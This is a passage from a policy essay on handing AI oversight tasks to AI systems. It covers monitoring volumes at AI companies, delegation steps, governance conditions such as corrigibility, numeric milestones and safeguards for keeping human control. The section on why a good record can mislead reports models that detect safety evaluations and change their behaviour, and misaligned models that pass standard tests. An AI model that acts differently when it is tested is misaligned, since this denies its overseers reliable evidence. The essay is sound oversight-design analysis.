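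UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

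The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is a political appeal, not an agreement. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and reports that Guterres wants compatible national approaches instead of a single model. Compatible national rules are easier to agree on because no state has to give up a power first. They could also prepare for a later transfer, since states that test models in the same way can more easily trust one another's results.

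There is no penalty for missing Guterres's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. That would leave about six months to finish a framework. Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on their permanent terms, even though they already had a working system and no superpower rival among them.

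## Passing oversight tasks to AI systems

AI systems produce far more activity than the staff of a national institute, a company's safety committee or an international inspectorate could read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, says that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts.

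Those figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If a person needed ten minutes for each (an invented figure), reading 50 million would take about 208,000 full-time staff, so some of the checking will go undone unless AI systems do it. At the same pace, about 420 people could read every flagged transcript, yet people read only one in 2,000 of them. The volume of transcripts explains why software does the first sorting, but it doesn't explain why people read so few of the flagged ones.

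Speed is another reason to pass oversight tasks to AI systems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's agent sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Without the wait, each session would be about five times as fast, so keeping people in the process puts a company at a greater disadvantage as the agents improve, especially if its competitors have taken people out.

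### Four steps of delegation

An overseer can pass a task to an AI system in four steps.

| Step | What the AI system does | What people still do | Use in oversight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Runs tests, searches records, summarises results | Interpret the evidence and decide | In use inside AI companies |
| Recommend | Flags cases or proposes a verdict | Decide each case | In use inside AI companies |
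| Decide, subject to reversal | Gives a verdict that stands unless a person overturns it | Check some verdicts | In effect, for most flags at Anthropic |
| Decide finally | Gives a verdict that nobody can overturn | Set the rules beforehand | Not for major decisions, on the public evidence |

AI agents already generate data for testing other models, then filter and analyse the results. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an AI monitor at OpenAI that examines coding agents' actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor runs after a session ends, so it can prompt an investigation but cannot prevent the first harmful action. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that the monitor sends between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions for review.

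A system can move from recommending to deciding without anyone announcing the change. Officially, Anthropic's monitors only suggest what people should look at, but automated filtering helps select the 50 transcripts that people read, and the software's decision stands for the other flags. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people have formal authority over every flag, but the software has real authority over nearly all of them.

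The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also warns that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The paper's detailed evidence is weaker than this warning. It includes Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, which does not measure who approves a release. Pistillo and colleagues themselves find that senior staff and safety committees still make the major decisions to proceed or stop.

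All of this evidence comes from companies checking their own agents. A law for a public oversight body should specify which of the four steps it permits for each kind of decision, because permission to "use automated tools" could cover all four.

### Rost's six conditions

The hardest case is a system far more capable than the people it governs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines a hypothetical system of this kind with a narrow constitutional mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must periodically renew its authority. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the problems in the table do not depend on a hostile AI.

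| Condition | What it requires | Finding for the hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can understand the reasons for decisions that bind them, and could reasonably accept them | Structural failure: people may be unable to follow the reasoning even with full access to it |
| Accountability | The authority discloses its conduct, justifies it to a competent body and faces consequences | Compromised, but technical progress might help |
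| Corrigibility | People can correct, restrict or shut down the authority in practice | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | People can contest decisions, so the authority has no unchecked power to interfere in their lives | Structural failure: the gap in ability gives it that power, even if it never uses it |
| Subsidiarity | Authority stays at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively | Structural failure: the mandate tends to grow |
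| Institutional resilience | The wider system of government survives if one part fails | Structural failure: everything depends on one system |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would persist no matter how people built the system. Better institutions might still fix two of the four failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory, because existing theories assume that people can understand whoever governs them.

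An AI system's mandate could grow without anyone breaking the law. A legislature that sees the system perform well in one field may give it authority over another. In a crisis, the system may act outside its mandate, and people may approve this afterwards because it worked.

Rost's comparison with central banks is the most useful part for a drafter. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still compare inflation with the target and replace the bank's governors. If overseers can't evaluate an AI system at all, its explanations, hearings about it and the threat of sanctions all lose their value. Adding another check gives little protection if it also depends on overseers being able to evaluate the system.

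One objection is that the framework guarantees its own result, because it takes its conditions from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers, then applies them to a ruler that it defines as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while a secret algorithm that American judges used in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. The framework can therefore distinguish between institutions, but the AI system's failures on legitimacy and non-domination still follow closely from how Rost defines the case. Rost also accepts that if researchers found ways to make the system's reasoning understandable, the legitimacy problem would become a technical one.

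A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), rates six existing arrangements on the same conditions, from "strong" to "failing". AISI fails on corrigibility because it cannot require changes to a model or block its release. AI companies' voluntary commitments fail on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience. The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI do best, partly because the agency can recall a device.

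These are one analyst's ratings of human institutions that deal with AI, so they do not test AI overseers. Rost acknowledges that they also can't show whether the voluntary commitments score badly because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. Still, good institutional design can plausibly protect corrigibility more easily than legitimacy, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, but people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

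### Milestones with numbers

Most delegation will involve less capable systems and smaller steps. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a preprint by an IBM employee in France, sets numerical conditions for each step. It is about companies' computer systems, not AI oversight, but its table of milestones has the form that a drafter needs. These are its main thresholds.

| Move | Performance required | Savings required, relative to total cost |
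|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 to 1: agents start to act | No unauthorised or unlogged action in 30 days; a successful rehearsal of cancelling permissions | None |
| Phase 1 to 2 | Routine work down at least 40%; at least 60% of triage events handled without a person; no action bypasses the controls | Measured, but no minimum |
| Phase 2 to 3 | Agents agree among themselves within half a second 95% of the time; more than 90% accuracy in finding the root cause of a fault | More than 1.5 times |
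| Phase 3 to 4 | Controls cover every class of action; fewer than 1% false positives when the system tests plans in isolation | More than 2 times |
| Phase 4 to consolidation | Infrastructure available at least 99.95% of the time; carbon footprint down at least 20% | More than 2 times over 12 months |

Every move between phases also requires a compliance audit, and failing any criterion suspends the move. Before any agent can act, the organisation must have working controls, reliable logs and named people in every supervisory role. Phase 0 cannot end while any of these roles is vacant, and the same rule would have been useful for Anthropic's Trust.

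Goujon calls the thresholds design targets and states that none of the book's values comes from a documented pilot. The figures of 60 and 90 percent are therefore examples of what a milestone might look like, and no measurements support them as safe levels.

Several thresholds would also measure the wrong thing in an oversight body. The share of events that agents handle without a person measures how much autonomy they use, not how well. A savings requirement would reward the body for paying fewer people to check. The accuracy target comes closest to testing judgement, but an error rate of one in ten may be tolerable for computer faults and disastrous for dangerous models. The 30 days without an unauthorised action mean little if the agents acted only a few times, so Goujon recommends a longer period for small pilots.

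Some of the rules behind the table are better than its numbers. Goujon treats a control that never refuses anything as a warning sign, and lets an agent's statements about itself tighten the agent's limits but never loosen them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) adopts the similar principle that trust should depend mainly on evidence from outside the system rather than on the system's stated confidence.

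By contrast, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* says only that agents should advance through "demonstrated reliability, alignment, and operational safety". Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration rather than a trial. Because the paper sets no thresholds, the quoted phrase is as open to interpretation as "adequately prepared" would be for the invented institute. There is still a case for leaving numbers out, because an email agent and a safety inspector need different standards, and a made-up number can look more scientific than it is.

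Wei's *AI Autonomous Governance* proposes a middle course with three tiers: advice, limited action and broad self-management. To move up, a system needs a record without major violations, an independent audit, and tests in which auditors stage violations to see whether its safeguards respond. It can move down after repeated audit failures, too many violations, a failed staged test or a major incident.

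Wei also gives figures, such as a maximum of ten seconds to suspend a system in an emergency, but labels them illustrative. Another is that the system's explanations must match its decision records in at least 90 percent of important cases. Wei concedes that researchers have not settled how to check whether an explanation reflects the real basis for a decision, so if a law adopted this figure now, nobody could reliably measure whether a system met it. A drafter could adopt Wei's rules for moving down immediately and set the thresholds after a pilot in the body's own work.

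### Why a good record can mislead

AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. Rost's companion paper cites research in which leading models detected safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy, and reports that they adjust their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A human institute can also prepare for a test, but its certifier can interview former staff and read years of its decisions. The unannounced checks suggested for the invented institute therefore matter more for an AI overseer, though passing them would not prove that it is trustworthy.

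Human correction can also make an AI system look more reliable than it is. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends measuring the system's output before people correct it, and measuring the organisation's final output separately. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 of 100 dangerous cases and human colleagues catch 15 of those 20. The organisation misses only 5 percent, which might look good enough to remove the colleagues, but the miss rate would then rise to 20 percent.

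An AI reviewer's accuracy on easy cases can hide its failures on rare, severe ones. If it handles 10,000 cases, of which ten are severe, it can miss half the severe cases and still be right 99.95 percent of the time. The transition condition should therefore require a separate score for severe cases. Because few real ones occur, most of the evidence would have to come from staged cases, which cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

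### Losing the ability to take authority back

People who delegate checking get less practice at it. Suppose a reviewer at the invented institute used to decide 200 cases a year, ten of them serious. If an AI system takes over 95 percent of the cases at random, the reviewer sees ten cases a year and, on average, a serious one only every two years. If the system refers only the cases it rates as difficult, the reviewer keeps practising on those but loses a sense of what a normal case looks like, and never sees a serious case that the system wrongly rated as easy.

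AI companies have described a related problem. One, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, said its teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand. OpenAI warned that if AI systems built their own successors, people could be "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Neither warning measures how fast skill declines. Pistillo and colleagues expect the problem to grow when agents also set research priorities, because people may then lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing.

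This weakens any step-back clause, because using one requires someone to show that the AI overseer has performed badly. In Rost's hypothetical case, only the system itself may understand whether the measures of its performance still capture what people care about. Officials could have the legal right to take the authority back, and even a working off switch, but no basis for deciding when to use them.

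An expiry date helps because the AI system's authority then ends unless somebody renews it. But renewal can become a formality if legislators have to rely on information from the system itself. The law could instead require human reviewers to decide a random sample of cases every month without seeing the system's decisions. This keeps the reviewers in practice and provides independent decisions to compare with the system's. If the reviewers can no longer do the work, the system would go back to only recommending decisions until they can.

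That rule limits the system in areas where it detects things that people can't, and the sample takes up skilled staff's time. The rule is worth these drawbacks for decisions about releasing dangerous models, but probably not for the first sorting of millions of transcripts.

### Human overseers fail too

Defenders of delegation can reply that critics compare AI systems with an ideal human reviewer. Real reviewers get tired, defer to their superiors and approve work they have not understood. Pistillo and colleagues describe people who face so much output that they must either rubber-stamp it or delegate more of the checking. Wei cites research pointing out that human decisions are also partly a "black box".

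Oversight by an AI system should be compared with what people would actually do in its place. If people have time to read one case in ten and catch 90 percent of the problems in those, they find 9 percent of all problems. An AI system that reads every case and catches 60 percent of the problems finds far more. This is a strong argument for letting AI systems gather evidence and make recommendations, since most cases would go unread without their help.

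This argument is weaker for final decisions. Ten copies of one AI system are likely to have the same blind spots, while those of ten human reviewers partly differ, so a single flaw in the AI could affect every case at once. A legislature can also question and dismiss an official who approves a dangerous release. A human approver's failings are a reason to test the approver, for example by mixing deliberately flawed proposals into the real ones, before concluding that a machine should decide instead.

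The direction of the decision matters too, because a wrong refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrong approval. Goujon requires human approval for every irreversible action, however minor. The invented institute could apply the same distinction:

> The AI system may pause a release for up to 72 hours. Only a named official may allow a release, extend a pause or end one early. The system's power to pause expires after 12 months unless the legislature renews it. No date or event gives the system any further power automatically.

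The last sentence rules out a long-stop date, because giving an AI system the power to approve releases would add risk instead of restraining it. The 72-hour pause is useful only if an official is available to review the case, because otherwise it would end without anyone having looked at the case.
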